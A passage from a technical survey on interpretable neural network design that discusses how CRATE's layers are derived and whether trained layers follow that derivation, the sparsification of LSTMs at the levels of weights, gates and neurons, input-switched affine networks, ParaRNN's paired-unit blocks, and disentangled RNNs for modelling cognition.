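The coding rate R(H) is roughly how much information it takes to store the vectors to a given accuracy, and it is large when the vectors spread out in many directions. R_c(H) adds up the coding rates of the vectors' projections onto several small sets of directions, and ‖H‖₀ counts the non-zero entries. In each layer, an attention step is supposed to lower R_c, and a step of ISTA handles the other terms.

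CRATE also has no single fixed model, because each layer has its own directions and dictionary. The longer version of *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) treats a layer's directions as a model of the vectors that enter that layer. This gives the directions a stated meaning, but they describe an intermediate product of the network, which is further from the data than a dictionary of image patterns.

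Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, checked whether CRATE's layers work as derived. R_c is a sum of terms ½ ln e, where each e is an eigenvalue of at least 1, and ln e is approximately (e − 1) − (e − 1)²/2. CRATE's attention step follows the gradient of only the second part, −(e − 1)²/2. Lowering that part raises e and therefore R_c. In a test with random vectors and twelve attention steps, R_c rose at every step.

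The complete layers did better before training, when the whole objective fell over roughly the first nine of twelve layers. Training on small photographs then raised it at nearly every layer. The strictly derived design, which uses the same directions in the attention step's output matrix, classified 76.87% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. Reversing the sign of the attention step, so that it does lower R_c, gave 81.52%. The original CRATE learns a separate output matrix, for which there is no derivation, and reached 86.67%. Across 32 trained models of the same width, the objective still correlated with the gap between training and validation loss (a rank correlation of 0.445), but the trained layers do not simply minimise it.

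More recent models rarely come with such a check. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different algorithm and keeps the part of the gradient that CRATE omits. Each layer mixes three terms, and the derivation requires their coefficients to stay non-negative and sum to 1 during training. Wisdom and colleagues had suggested a similar constraint for λ₂. With a third fewer parameters than CRATE, the model scores 88.88% on CIFAR-10, against CRATE's 89.18%. Bai and colleagues report accuracy, size and training loss, but not whether the trained layers lower the objective.

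*Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) derives an attention step of this kind as a way of removing noise. The same operation can thus have two derivations, and what its weights mean depends on which one a reader adopts.

*PRISM* (Huang, 2026) at least examines a trained model's behaviour. Its language model has "signal" heads and "noise" heads, and attention maps show the signal head attending to distant words and the noise head to nearby ones. This evidence is preliminary. Huang also gave the two kinds of head different position codes, meant to favour long and short distances, so the difference in attention may come from that choice rather than from the coding rate.

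Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, note that trained unfolded transformers do not improve steadily from layer to layer, because nothing guarantees that the learned weights meet the conditions for descent. They train transformers under a constraint that the average loss must fall by a set fraction at every layer. This is the loss on the task, such as classifying film reviews, not the objective from which an architecture was derived. The constraint also works on RoBERTa, an ordinary text model whose weights never had stated roles. RoBERTa's loss then falls smoothly over its 24 layers and its accuracy drops less when noise is added, but its individual weights are no easier to read.

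## Three levels of sparsity in LSTMs: weights, gates and neurons

Unfolded networks start from a probabilistic model and tend to lose its meanings during training. Another approach starts from an ordinary LSTM, whose weights never had stated meanings, and removes as many weights as possible without harming the predictions. Lobacheva, Chirkova and Vetrov did this at three levels in *Bayesian Sparsification of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018): single weights, gates and whole neurons. Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues added a second method and larger models in *Structured Sparsification of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). They mainly wanted to make networks smaller and faster, and they ran no study with human readers, but they also looked at which gates survived on each task and drew conclusions about how the networks work.

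### Constant gates and removed neurons

A neuron here means one memory cell together with its gates and its entry in the hidden state. Lobacheva and colleagues count the candidate g as a gate, so each neuron has four gates. The forget gate of neuron k depends on the previous hidden state and the input only through row k of W_f and row k of V_f. If every weight in both rows is zero, the gate equals sigm(b_k) at every step, where the constant b_k is the gate's bias. With b_k = 2.94, for example, the gate is 0.95 whatever the input, so the cell loses 5% of its content per step. In an LSTM with 128 neurons and 300 inputs, one fixed number then replaces 428 weights.

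A neuron can be removed only when all its outgoing weights are zero. These weights carry its output to all the gates at the next step and to the next layer, so without them the neuron affects nothing and its incoming weights can be removed too.

In *Learning Intrinsic Sparse Structures within Long Short-Term Memory*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2017) argued that a single gate cannot be deleted from an LSTM. The network multiplies the gate and cell vectors entry by entry, so they must all have the same length. Wen and colleagues therefore removed only whole neurons, with all four gates at once. Making a gate constant avoids this problem because the gate keeps its place in the vector.

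### Lasso and overlapping groups

One of the two methods adds penalties to the training objective. The lasso penalises the absolute value of each weight, as in sparse recovery, and pulls every non-zero weight towards zero with the same strength λ. Group lasso penalises the Euclidean length of a group of weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The pull on a weight w is λ · w/length, which shrinks all the weights in the group by the same proportion, so the group tends to reach zero as a whole.

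Lobacheva and colleagues define five groups of weights for each neuron. Four each contain the incoming weights of one gate, and the fifth contains the neuron's outgoing weights. The groups overlap. For example, the weight from neuron 3 to the forget gate of neuron 7 belongs to both neuron 3's outgoing group and that forget gate's incoming group. Wen and colleagues had earlier put all these weights into a single group per neuron, so their method cannot make one gate constant while the others keep working.

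In practice, the penalties bring weights close to zero but not exactly to zero, because each training step moves them a little. The method therefore sets every weight below a threshold (0.0001 in these experiments) to zero during training.

### Sparse variational dropout

The other method comes from *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov, 2017). It replaces each weight with a Gaussian distribution with mean θ and variance σ², and training adjusts both. For every batch of data, the method draws a value for each weight and uses those values to compute the predictions. The objective penalizes the distance between these Gaussians and a log-uniform prior, whose density is proportional to 1/|w|.

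With this prior, the penalty depends only on the ratio α = σ²/θ². Up to a constant, it is approximately

0.5 ln(1 + 1/α) + 0.636 · (1 − sigm(1.87 + 1.49 ln α))

*Bayesian Compression for Natural Language Processing* (Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov, 2018) prints this with the opposite sign. The penalty falls from 2.94 at α = 0.01 to 0.43 at α = 1 and 0.03 at α = 20, so it favours noisy weights over precise ones. But noise in a weight that matters makes the predictions worse, so training keeps that weight precise. If a weight contributes little, its α grows. Large noise around a large mean would still disturb the predictions, so the mean and the variance both shrink towards zero.

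After training, the method removes every weight whose signal-to-noise ratio θ²/σ² is below 0.05, meaning its standard deviation is more than about 4.5 times its mean. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.1, a weight with mean 0.5 has a ratio of 25 and is kept, while a weight with mean 0.02 has a ratio of 0.04 and is removed. The method then fixes the remaining weights at their means.

Chirkova and colleagues adapted the method to recurrent networks. Since an RNN uses the same weights at every step, they draw one value per weight and keep it for the whole sequence.

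To remove groups, Lobacheva and colleagues use an idea from Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017), in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, who let all the weights of a neuron share one variable. The LSTM gets such a variable z for each gate and each neuron:

```
f_t = sigm( z_f · (W_f h_(t−1) + V_f x_t) + b_f )     (likewise i, o and g)
h_t = z_h · o_t · tanh(c_t)
```

Each z has its own mean and variance, with the same prior and the same cutoff of 0.05. A zero entry in z_f makes the corresponding forget gate constant, and a zero entry in z_h removes the corresponding neuron. Each recurrent weight is multiplied by two z values, one for the neuron it comes from and one for the gate it leads to.

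The only informative thing about z is whether it is zero. The size of a non-zero z has no meaning on its own, because doubling it and halving all the weights behind it leaves the network unchanged. The penalty doesn't change either, because α stays the same.

### Whether the method is Bayesian

The surviving weights do not have model-level interpretability, although the terms "prior" and "posterior" could suggest that they do. The prior describes the weights rather than the text, and no stated model of language assigns a role to any surviving weight.

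The log-uniform prior is also not a probability distribution, because the area under 1/|w| is infinite near zero. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, proved that the posterior generally isn't one either. It could be one only if the data were impossible when a weight is exactly zero, which is almost never true in a neural network. They conclude that the method is a penalty that produces zeros, like the lasso, and that the trained variances do not measure uncertainty in the usual way.

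Kharitonov, Molchanov and Vetrov (2018) replied with a different derivation in *Variational Dropout via Empirical Bayes*. It gives each weight a proper Gaussian prior, with a variance fitted to the data during training, and leads to a similar objective with comparable results. The method can therefore still be interpreted as Bayesian, but this does little to help someone understand a trained LSTM, because either derivation explains only why a weight is zero.

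Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, later compared variational dropout with magnitude pruning, a simpler way of compressing networks that removes the smallest weights step by step during training. On a translation transformer with at least 80% of the weights removed, magnitude pruning did better and trained 1.65 times faster. On an image classifier, variational dropout did better at high sparsity. They did not test recurrent networks or the removal of groups of weights.

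### How zeros at one level help at the next

Lobacheva and colleagues describe their three levels as a hierarchy in which zero weights help to make gates constant and constant gates help to remove neurons. For group lasso, this follows from the formula for the pull on each weight. A group of a hundred weights of 0.1 has a length of 1, so the pull on each weight is 0.1λ. If the ordinary lasso has already set 99 of them to zero, the group's length is 0.1 and the pull on the last weight is λ, ten times as much. The group penalty is therefore most effective at removing groups that are already nearly empty.

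When a gate becomes constant, all its incoming weights are zero, including one from each neuron, so every neuron has one fewer outgoing weight. Removing a neuron also takes one incoming weight away from every gate.

The group variables work slightly differently. Noise in z_f affects the predictions only through the weights in its group. As these weights approach zero, the noise does less damage, so the penalty increases it until z_f falls below the cutoff.

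Some evidence comes from an experiment by Wen and colleagues without a group penalty. They applied the ordinary lasso to a language model with two LSTM layers of 1,500 neurons each. About 92% of the weights in the first layer and 90% in the second became zero, while test perplexity went from 78.57 to 78.60. In 504 neurons of the first layer and 220 of the second, all the weights were zero. Each neuron's group has at least 24,000 weights, so if the zeros had fallen at random, the chance of a group containing only zeros would be below 10^−900. The zeros therefore do gather in the same neurons, although part of the reason may be that those neurons were already useless.

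### Results

Lobacheva and colleagues tested the variational method on text classification and language modeling. The classifiers labeled IMDb film reviews as positive or negative and sorted AGNews news articles into four categories. The language models predicted the Penn Treebank by character or by word. Each cell of the table gives the score, the number of neurons and the number of gates that still vary.

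| Task and measure | Dense LSTM | Weights only | Weights and neurons | Weights, gates and neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, accuracy | 84.1%; 128; 512 | 83.6%; 8; 17 | 84.0%; 5; 12 | 84.0%; 4; 6 |
| AGNews, accuracy | 90.6%; 512; 2,048 | 89.1%; 34; 76 | 88.6%; 17; 62 | 88.4%; 14; 39 |
| Characters, bits | 1.454; 1,000; 4,000 | 1.429; 431; 1,718 | 1.430; 390; 1,560 | 1.425; 404; 1,563 |
| Words, one layer, perplexity | 129.3; 256; 1,024 | 109.2; 156; 288 | 111.0; 127; 276 | 116.5; 117; 201 |
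| Words, two layers, perplexity | 114.4; 400; 1,600 | 109.9; 179; 633 | 104.8; 178; 664 | 104.5; 160; 546 |

The sparse classifiers also have a variable z for each word in the vocabulary, so that words can drop out.

On film reviews, the network shrinks from 128 neurons to 4 and from 512 gates to 6, and makes about one more mistake per 800 reviews. On news, the error rate rises more, from 9.4% to 11.6%, and most of that increase already occurs when only weights are removed.

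The character model gains nothing from the gate variables. Of the 1,616 gates in its remaining neurons, all but 53 still vary, and it keeps more neurons than the version without gate variables. Lobacheva and colleagues suggest that predicting characters is harder and needs the full gate mechanism.

With a single layer, the word model gets worse at each added level, from 109.2 to 116.5, or about 6% less probability for the correct word. The two-layer model of 2019 scores best with all three levels. The newer model also has an embedding layer, which turns each word into a short vector before the LSTM, and it trained for 50 passes through the data instead of 150. No experiment separates these differences, so the cause is unclear. In the one-layer model, 57% of the gates in the surviving neurons are constant, compared with 15% in the two-layer model, so the one-layer model may have lost gates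 it needed.

Every sparse language model in the table beats its dense baseline, but this is weak evidence that sparsity itself helps, because the dense networks overfitted and Lobacheva and colleagues had to stop their training early. The large word model, with two layers of 1,500 neurons, is a fairer test because its dense version uses ordinary dropout against overfitting. That dense version has a test perplexity of 78.57. With the lasso method at two levels, perplexity falls to 77.62, with 718 neurons and 2,872 varying gates. With all three levels it is 77.82, with 646 neurons and 2,299 varying gates. Lobacheva and colleagues chose the strength of the penalties so that the two sparse versions would predict about equally well, so this is their best evidence that the gate level helps to remove neurons. The tables give one score per model, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

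Shrinking a large LSTM can work better than training a small one from the start. Wen and colleagues used group lasso to reduce the large word model to 373 and 315 neurons, with a perplexity of 78.65. A dense LSTM with exactly those sizes, trained from the start, reached a worse perplexity of 85.66. Gale and colleagues found a similar gap for networks with individual weights removed. Lobacheva and colleagues do not report testing whether an LSTM with four neurons could learn to classify film reviews from the start.

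### What is left of the review classifier

The film-review network shows how much sparsity can do to make a model readable. Its embedding table has one row for each word, which gives 20,000 × 300 = 6 million weights. The LSTM has 4 × 128 × (300 + 128) = 219,136 weights, and the output layer adds a few hundred at most. The reported compression is 19,747-fold, which leaves about 315 of the 6.2 million weights.

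Most of these weights are not in the LSTM. Only one of the 300 embedding components survives, so each remaining word is represented by a single number. Each varying gate then has at most one weight on the input and four on the previous hidden state, so the six gates have at most 30 weights in total. Nearly all the other weights must be the numbers that represent words. For the same reason, the gate level hardly changes the number of weights in this model. Removing only weights and words leaves about 335 weights, just 20 more, but keeps twice as many neurons and almost three times as many gates.

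Chirkova and colleagues print the vocabulary of a closely related network, which kept 292 words, one embedding component and eight neurons. The list includes "great", "awful", "boring" and "masterpiece", as well as the ratings 1 to 4 and 7 to 9, but not the middling 5 and 6. Each word's embedding value tracks its sentiment score, the difference between the shares of positive and negative reviews in which it occurs. Few other models let a person check so easily which words they respond to. Some entries are worrying, such as "Tony" and "Stewart", which may reflect the films in this collection more than sentiment.

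The small vocabulary lowered the score. Chirkova and colleagues' network scored 85.1% without the word variables, when it kept 4,611 words, and 83.6% with them.

A word outside the vocabulary still counts as a step. Its input is zero, but the gates apply as usual, so the cells keep losing content. If a forget gate stays at 0.98, a contribution of 0.5 from the word "great" shrinks to 0.27 after thirty irrelevant words. A list of words and their numbers doesn't show this decay.

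The other networks are still far from readable. By the same calculation, the news classifier has about 12,000 weights left and the character model has more than 400,000.

### What the gates suggest about each task

In the review classifier, many output gates are constant and the candidates g vary. Lobacheva and colleagues attribute this to the task. A classifier gives its answer once, at the end of the text, so it doesn't need to control what its cells output at each step, but it does need to write new information into them. With constant input and forget gates, each cell holds a running total of g that slowly fades. This, together with the single sentiment number per word, suggests that the network does little more than add up the sentiment of the words. The word list is consistent with this account, but nobody has tested it by replacing the network with such a sum.

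Language models, by contrast, have to predict at every step from a memory that also holds information for later steps. Their output gates mostly vary, as one would expect if the gates select what is relevant to the current prediction.

The patterns do not depend on the gate variables. When Lobacheva and colleagues removed only individual weights, they again found constant output gates in the review classifier and, in the second layer of the small word model, neurons in which only the output gate varies. They conclude that the structure already exists in LSTMs and depends on the task.

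They also report that the same gates become constant under the lasso method. The counts for the small word model don't fit this well. With the variational method, 11 of the 208 gates in the first layer and 83 of the 432 in the second are constant. With the lasso method, 63 of 256 are constant in the first layer and 18 of 460 in the second. A neuron in which only the output gate varies has three constant gates, so the second layer can contain at most 27 such neurons with the variational method and 6 with the lasso. Both methods may produce the same kind of pattern, but how common it is in each layer seems to depend on the method.

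### Do neurons with only a free output gate have short memories?

Lobacheva and colleagues interpret these neurons as short-term memory. They argue that if f, i and g are constant, the cell state c_t can only rise or only fall, so tanh(c_t) is always 1 or −1 after the first few steps. The neuron then outputs o_t or −o_t and works like a unit of a plain recurrent network.

The first part of this argument is not generally true. With constant gates, c_t = f · c_(t−1) + i · g approaches the value

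c = i · g / (1 − f)

and stays there. If f = 0.95, i = 0.9 and g = 0.8, this is 14.4, and tanh(14.4) is 1 for all practical purposes. After only three steps tanh(c_t) is already 0.97. But if all three are 0.5, the cell settles at 0.5 and tanh(0.5) is 0.46. The claim therefore depends on the biases, and above all on a forget gate that is nearly open. If the forget gate is closed, the cell never exceeds 1 in absolute value, and its tanh never exceeds 0.76. In their 2018 paper, Lobacheva and colleagues write that many constant gates do stand fully open or fully closed, so the claim may hold for many of their neurons.

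Whatever value the cell settles at, tanh(c_t) becomes a constant K, and the unit's output is K · o_t. Multiplying the outgoing weights by K lets a plain recurrent unit with output o_t replace the LSTM unit without changing the network's behavior. The cell no longer stores anything about the text, so any memory has to pass through the hidden state.

But a plain recurrent unit can have a long memory. Suppose K = 1 and the output gate has a weight of 10 on the neuron's own previous output and a bias of −5. If the output is 0.007, it stays at 0.007. If an input adds 10 to the sum inside the gate at one step, the output jumps to 0.99 and stays there until a later input pushes it back down. With only its output gate varying, this neuron could store whether a quotation is open, for as long as necessary.

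The pattern of gates alone can't show that a neuron has a short memory; that has to be measured. Lobacheva and colleagues calculated how strongly each neuron's output responds to a small change in the input at earlier steps, averaged over the validation text. Neurons in which only the output gate varies responded to the most recent steps and hardly at all to inputs 20 to 100 steps back. Most neurons whose four gates all vary still responded to those distant inputs.

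This measurement would give the wrong result for the neuron in the example. When the neuron's output is 0.99, a small disturbance shrinks to 7% of its size at each step, so about two millionths of it remain after five steps. By this measure the neuron's memory is very short, although it still holds what happened a thousand steps ago. A better test would replace an earlier stretch of the text and check whether the neuron's output changes. Short memory is still the more likely explanation for most of these neurons, since holding a value in this way takes strong weights of just the right size. But the gate pattern only suggests a neuron's function and doesn't define it.

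### Later work on structured sparsity

Most later research on removing parts of recurrent models has also aimed at speed. *Structured Pruning of Recurrent Neural Networks through Neuron Selection* (2019) attaches an on-off switch to each neuron and penalises the number of switches that are on, instead of the size of the weights. It reports better results than group lasso.

Newer studies apply the idea to Mamba, a recurrent language model in which each entry of the hidden state decays at its own rate and does not feed into the others. This makes the groups much easier to choose than in an LSTM, where every neuron feeds the gates of all the others. *PerfMamba* (2025) removes an entry together with all the parameters that write to it, let it decay and read from it. *SparseSSM* (2025) removes half the entries from a 370-million-parameter Mamba model with negligible loss of accuracy and no further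 training, and makes the recurrent part 1.72 times faster. *GHOST* (2026) chooses which entries to remove by their effect on the model's predictions for a sample of text. These methods make the state smaller, but the remaining entries have no clearer meaning than before.

*Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses switches on whole units to keep room for new tasks. A network learned four systems of equations in turn and kept between about 112 and 124 units, depending on the penalties. In one setting, its error on the second system, the chaotic Lorenz equations, rose only from 0.23 to 0.28 after it had learned the others.

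*Exploring Neural Granger Causality with xLSTMs* (2025) comes closest to using sparsity for explanation. It forecasts several time series with an extended form of the LSTM and applies group lasso to the first layer, grouping the weights by input series. If a group reaches zero, that series has no influence on the forecast. If it stays nonzero, the series' past helps to predict the target, which is what Granger causality means. A zero group therefore has a definite meaning in terms of the data, unlike a zero weight between two hidden neurons. But when two series carry the same information, the penalty may keep either one and remove the other, which then looks irrelevant even though it would have predicted the target just as well.

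## Recurrent networks split into linear or small parts

Removing weights from an LSTM still leaves its parts interacting through the remaining gates. Some designs limit these interactions from the start. The input-switched affine network has no activation function, so the effects of different characters add up. ParaRNN divides the hidden state into pairs of units, and no pair affects another. In a disentangled RNN, training penalises every variable the network stores and every input it uses.

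### One matrix for each symbol

Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, give every symbol x its own matrix W_x and its own vector b_x. The symbol that arrives at step t selects the update:

h_t = W_x h_(t−1) + b_x

The network then computes a score for each possible next symbol, U h_t + b_out, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An HMM's filter looks much the same once its two tables are combined into one matrix per symbol. But the entries of W_x aren't probabilities, because they can be any numbers, including negative ones.

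Without an activation function, the update can be substituted into itself. Write W_s and b_s for the matrix and vector of the symbol at step s. After two steps, the hidden state is W_2 W_1 h_0 + W_2 b_1 + b_2, and after t steps the scores are

```
scores = b_out + U W_t … W_1 h_0 + κ_1 + κ_2 + … + κ_t

κ_s = U W_t W_(t−1) … W_(s+1) b_s
```

The vector κ_s is the contribution of the symbol at step s. It depends on that symbol and the ones after it, but not on anything earlier. A network with tanh can't be separated this way, because the effect of a symbol depends on the network's state when the symbol arrives.

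Foerster and colleagues use this to explain single predictions. After "annual reve", their network predicts an "n", as in "revenue". If they leave out the contributions of the characters in "annual", it predicts an "r", as in "reverse". Adding up the contributions of a word's characters shows, for example, that "was" and "higher" both strongly affect the prediction of "than". On average, a character's contribution shrinks quickly over the next ten characters or so and more slowly after that. Letting the network use more than about ten past characters hardly improves its predictions.

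### What a contribution leaves out

Suppose a network has one hidden unit, which is also its output, and starts at 0. The letter "a" halves the state and adds 1, and the letter "e" reverses its sign. After "aae" the state is −1.5. The formula attributes −0.5 of this to the first "a", −1 to the second and nothing to the "e", even though the output would have been +1.5 without the "e". The formula assigns no contribution to a letter that acts only through its matrix, because the letter's whole effect is included in the contributions of the letters before it.

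The split is also not unique. Foerster and colleagues make this point about Murdoch and Szlam's method for splitting an LSTM's output, but it applies to their own network too. Adding a constant vector c to every hidden state leaves every prediction the same if b_x becomes b_x + c − W_x c, h_0 becomes h_0 + c and b_out becomes b_out − U c. In the example, setting c = 1 changes the contributions of the three letters from −0.5, −1 and 0 to −0.75, −1.5 and 2. The starting state and b_out contribute the remaining −1.25, so the total is still −1.5.

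Comparing two texts avoids this problem. If another word replaces "annual", the constant c cancels, and the scores change by the difference between the two hidden states at the end of that word, multiplied by the later matrices and U. Comparing "annual" with a stated alternative is therefore a better way to learn what it does than deleting its contribution.

In the trained network, the zero state seems to be a sensible reference point. The probabilities given by b_out alone are close to the overall letter frequencies, and adding the contribution of the latest letter gives approximately the frequencies of letter pairs. The training objective does not require this, so it has to be checked for each new network.

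### Text scores and the cost of a larger vocabulary

The table gives bits per character on text8 for networks of at most the stated size. Foerster and colleagues took the scores of the other networks from an earlier study that used the same tuning procedure.

| Network | 80,000 parameters | 320,000 parameters | 1.28 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN | 1.88 | 1.69 | 1.59 |
| GRU | 1.83 | 1.66 | 1.59 |
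| LSTM | 1.85 | 1.68 | 1.59 |
| Input-switched affine network | 1.92 | 1.71 | 1.58 |

The largest version has 216 hidden units and predicts about as well as the HMM of Zhang and colleagues with 524,288 states, which scored 1.57. Switching between matrices makes this possible. A linear network that used the same recurrent matrix for all letters scored 3.1 whatever its size, and adding a nonlinear output stage only lowered the score to 2.15.

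Because each symbol has its own matrix, the number of parameters grows with the vocabulary. With 27 symbols and 216 units, the network has 27 × 217² + 216 = 1,271,619 parameters. When Foerster and colleagues used the 729 possible pairs of characters as symbols, a similar number of parameters allowed only about 41 units. That network scored 3.55 bits per pair, compared with 3.4 for an LSTM. With 50,000 symbols, the same number of parameters would allow only four units, and keeping all 216 would take about 2.4 billion parameters.

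More varied text causes difficulties even at the character level. On the One Billion Word data, the best version scored 1.36 bits per character with 41 million parameters, while an LSTM with 44 million scored 1.1, which means it gave the correct character about 20% more probability. The design does not work for continuous inputs, such as a patient's blood pressure, because it would need a matrix for every possible value. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a second network could generate the matrices from the input, but then a reader would have to understand that network as well.

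### A complete solution for counting brackets

In the opening example, storing the sum and difference of two counters hid both memories. In a linear network, a reader can undo such mixing exactly. For any invertible matrix M, one can replace each W_x by M W_x M⁻¹, each b_x by M b_x, h_0 by M h_0 and U by U M⁻¹ without changing any prediction. Finding an M that makes the matrices readable is difficult.

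Foerster and colleagues managed this for a 35-unit network that tracks how deeply round and square brackets are nested, up to a depth of 5. At each step the network must output both depths from the previous step, so it needs a memory. In the new coordinates, 24 of the 35 dimensions matter. Twelve hold the current depths, with six positions for each kind of bracket and a 1 in the position that matches its depth. The other twelve hold the output.

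The matrix for "[" copies the current depths into the output positions, moves the 1 for square brackets up one place and leaves the round brackets alone. If the maximum depth were 2, the part that does the counting would be

```
| 0  0  0 |
| 1  0  0 |
| 0  1  1 |
```

This turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0) and then into (0, 0, 1), where it stays. Anyone can check that the matrix counts correctly. The other bracket matrices work the same way, which makes this one of the few trained networks to have been explained so completely.

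But Foerster and colleagues found these coordinates by using regression to look for a basis in which the hidden states would consist of zeros and ones marking the depths. They could do this because they knew what the network had to count, and nobody has a comparable list of what a network must track in English. For the text network, they only separated the 27 dimensions that the output uses from the 189 that it does not. Within those 27 dimensions, the vectors b_x for vowels resemble one another, as do those for consonants. Foerster and colleagues leave an automatic search for sparse coordinates to future work, so the 27 matrices of 216 × 216 numbers remain mostly unexplained.

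### Eigenvalues as decays and waves

When a linear network uses one recurrent matrix W for all inputs, an input from j steps ago has since been multiplied by W j times. The eigenvalues of W describe the effect. A number λ is an eigenvalue of W if multiplying some non-zero vector by W is the same as multiplying it by λ. The part of an input along that vector is therefore multiplied by λ^j over j steps. The matrix in the opening example, with entries 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7, has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. These are the decay rates of two counters that are not visible in the matrix's entries.

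Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, which come in pairs. Such a pair turns a vector while shrinking it. The simplest case is

```
W = γ · |  cos θ   sin θ |
        | −sin θ   cos θ |
```

which turns a vector by the angle θ and multiplies its length by γ. For example, let γ = 0.9 and θ = 30°. If an input sets the state to (1, 0) and nothing follows, the first unit is at 0 after three steps, −0.53 after six, 0 again after nine and 0.28 after twelve. This is a damped wave with a period of twelve steps, which would suit monthly data with a yearly cycle.

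For any 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the eigenvalue pair is complex if (a + d)² is less than 4(ad − bc). Then γ = √(ad − bc) and cos θ = (a + d)/(2γ). The matrix with rows (1.06, −0.7) and (0.4, 0.5) has almost exactly the same γ and θ as the one above, although it looks quite different.

### Small networks side by side

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ParaRNN*, call these decays and waves recurrence features. Their network consists of many small plain RNNs, by default with two units each. Every small network k reads the input and its own previous state,

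h_t^(k) = σ( W^(k) h_(t−1)^(k) + V^(k) x_t + b^(k) )

and a mixing matrix F (not the prediction matrix of the SISTA-RNN) combines all the small states into the layer's output. The full recurrent matrix therefore has 2 × 2 blocks along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. A layer of 128 units has 64 blocks with 256 recurrent weights in total, instead of 16,384.

A density theorem justifies the choice of two units. Any matrix with an even number of rows and a rank of at least two is arbitrarily close to one that a change of basis splits into 2 × 2 blocks. This is because an arbitrarily small adjustment can make all the eigenvalues different. Each complex pair then gets its own block, and the real eigenvalues fill the remaining blocks in pairs.

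The theorem fails for 1 × 1 blocks, which allow only real eigenvalues. Eigenvalues change continuously with a matrix's entries, so matrices with only real eigenvalues cannot get arbitrarily close to a matrix whose complex eigenvalues produce waves. The IndRNN from the moving-digit tests has 1 × 1 blocks.

Cai and colleagues tested block sizes on data simulated from a plain RNN with 128 units. The error dropped considerably when the blocks grew from one unit to two and changed little as they grew further.

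They also counted the features in ordinary trained networks. Almost all were simple decays or simple waves, and waves were more common. The more complicated features that repeated eigenvalues can produce were nearly absent. These counts are weak evidence about the data. Repeated eigenvalues require exact coincidences among the weights, which training would almost never produce, and waves are common even in random matrices. If the entries of a 128 × 128 matrix are independent standard normal numbers, the probability that all 128 eigenvalues are real is 2^(−4064).

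A complex pair also may not produce a visible wave. With γ = 0.5 and θ = 10°, the first unit takes nine steps to reach zero, and by then less than 1% of the original signal is left. A match with a known cycle would be a stronger sign that the features describe the data. For example, in a network trained on hourly electricity readings, one could look for a lasting wave with θ close to 15°, a period of about 24 hours.

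### What the nonlinearity and the mixing matrix change

The theorem is about matrices, so it carries over exactly only to linear networks, where the change of basis can move into the mixing matrix. With tanh, the order of mixing and activation matters. For two signals that both equal 1, summing first gives tanh(2) = 0.96, while summing afterwards gives 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that moving the mixing outside the activation is an approximation. ParaRNN is therefore a new, well-motivated model, and rearranging a plain RNN's weights does not in general produce an equivalent ParaRNN.

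The same problem affects the eigenvalues of each block. In a unit with λ = 0.9, the effect of the previous state on the current one is 0.9 times the slope of tanh at that point. Near zero the slope is 1, but when the sum inside the tanh is 1, the slope is 0.42 and 38% of a small change carries over to the next step. How fast the state decays therefore depends on the data as well as on λ. If λ is above 1, a linear unit would grow without limit, but a tanh unit can hold a value indefinitely. With λ = 2 and no further input, for example, it can stay at 0.96 or at −0.96.

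The mixing matrix F also makes the small networks harder to read. With 128 units, it has 16,384 entries, 64 times as many as all the recurrent blocks combined. If a linear output layer follows, multiplying it by F leaves two weights per block for each predicted quantity, which would be easy to read. But in their forecasting experiments, Cai and colleagues used a nonlinear feedforward network for mixing, so the prediction is no longer a sum of separate contributions from the blocks. They also stacked two recurrent layers. Each block in the upper layer receives the states of all the blocks below, which restores much of the interaction that the design removed within each layer.

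The table compares networks divided into pairs with their ordinary versions. The forecasting row shows how many comparisons each version did better in, across several data sets, forecasting distances and error measures. The other rows show accuracy.

| Task | Plain RNN | ParaRNN | LSTM | LSTM in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting transformer temperature and weather, wins | 7 | 27 | 7 | 26 |
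| Handwritten digits, pixels in a scrambled order | 90.31% | 93.93% | 94.20% | 94.10% |
| Small colour photographs, pixel by pixel | 31.80% | 36.37% | 66.35% | 66.40% |
| Strains of worm, from recordings of 17,984 steps | 43.33% | 43.59% | 42.82% | 43.59% |

Dividing the network into pairs does not seem to harm its predictions. Cai and colleagues note that the gains over the plain RNN on images may come partly from the added mixing stage. On the worm recordings, all four networks are wrong more than half the time, so those results are a weak test of any of them.

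Cai and colleagues also prove that deep ParaRNNs can approximate any sufficiently smooth function at the same rate as ordinary deep RNNs. But the width in the theorem contains the factor 3^(mT) for sequences of T steps with m numbers each. For 20 steps of a single number, the width is more than 200 billion units, so the guarantee does not cover networks of practical size.

ParaRNN handles a larger vocabulary as any RNN does, because inputs enter through V. The number of blocks grows with the size of the state. A person can calculate γ and θ for each of 64 pairs in an afternoon, but would still need to find out what each pair responds to and how later layers use it.

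### Noise that closes unneeded memories

Psychologists often describe how an animal learns with a few variables and a rule for updating each one. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, wanted a network that would find such descriptions by learning to predict an animal's choices. Their disentangled RNN has five variables. A separate small network updates each variable, so the rules do not share any weights:

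new value = (1 − w) · old value + w · u

The small network for that variable calculates both the target u and the weight w, much as in a GRU.

Every variable has to pass through a noisy channel, or bottleneck, on its way to the next step. The bottleneck multiplies a value z by m and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. Further bottlenecks stand between each update network and each of its possible inputs. At every step, a bottleneck adds the cost

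½ (m²z² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

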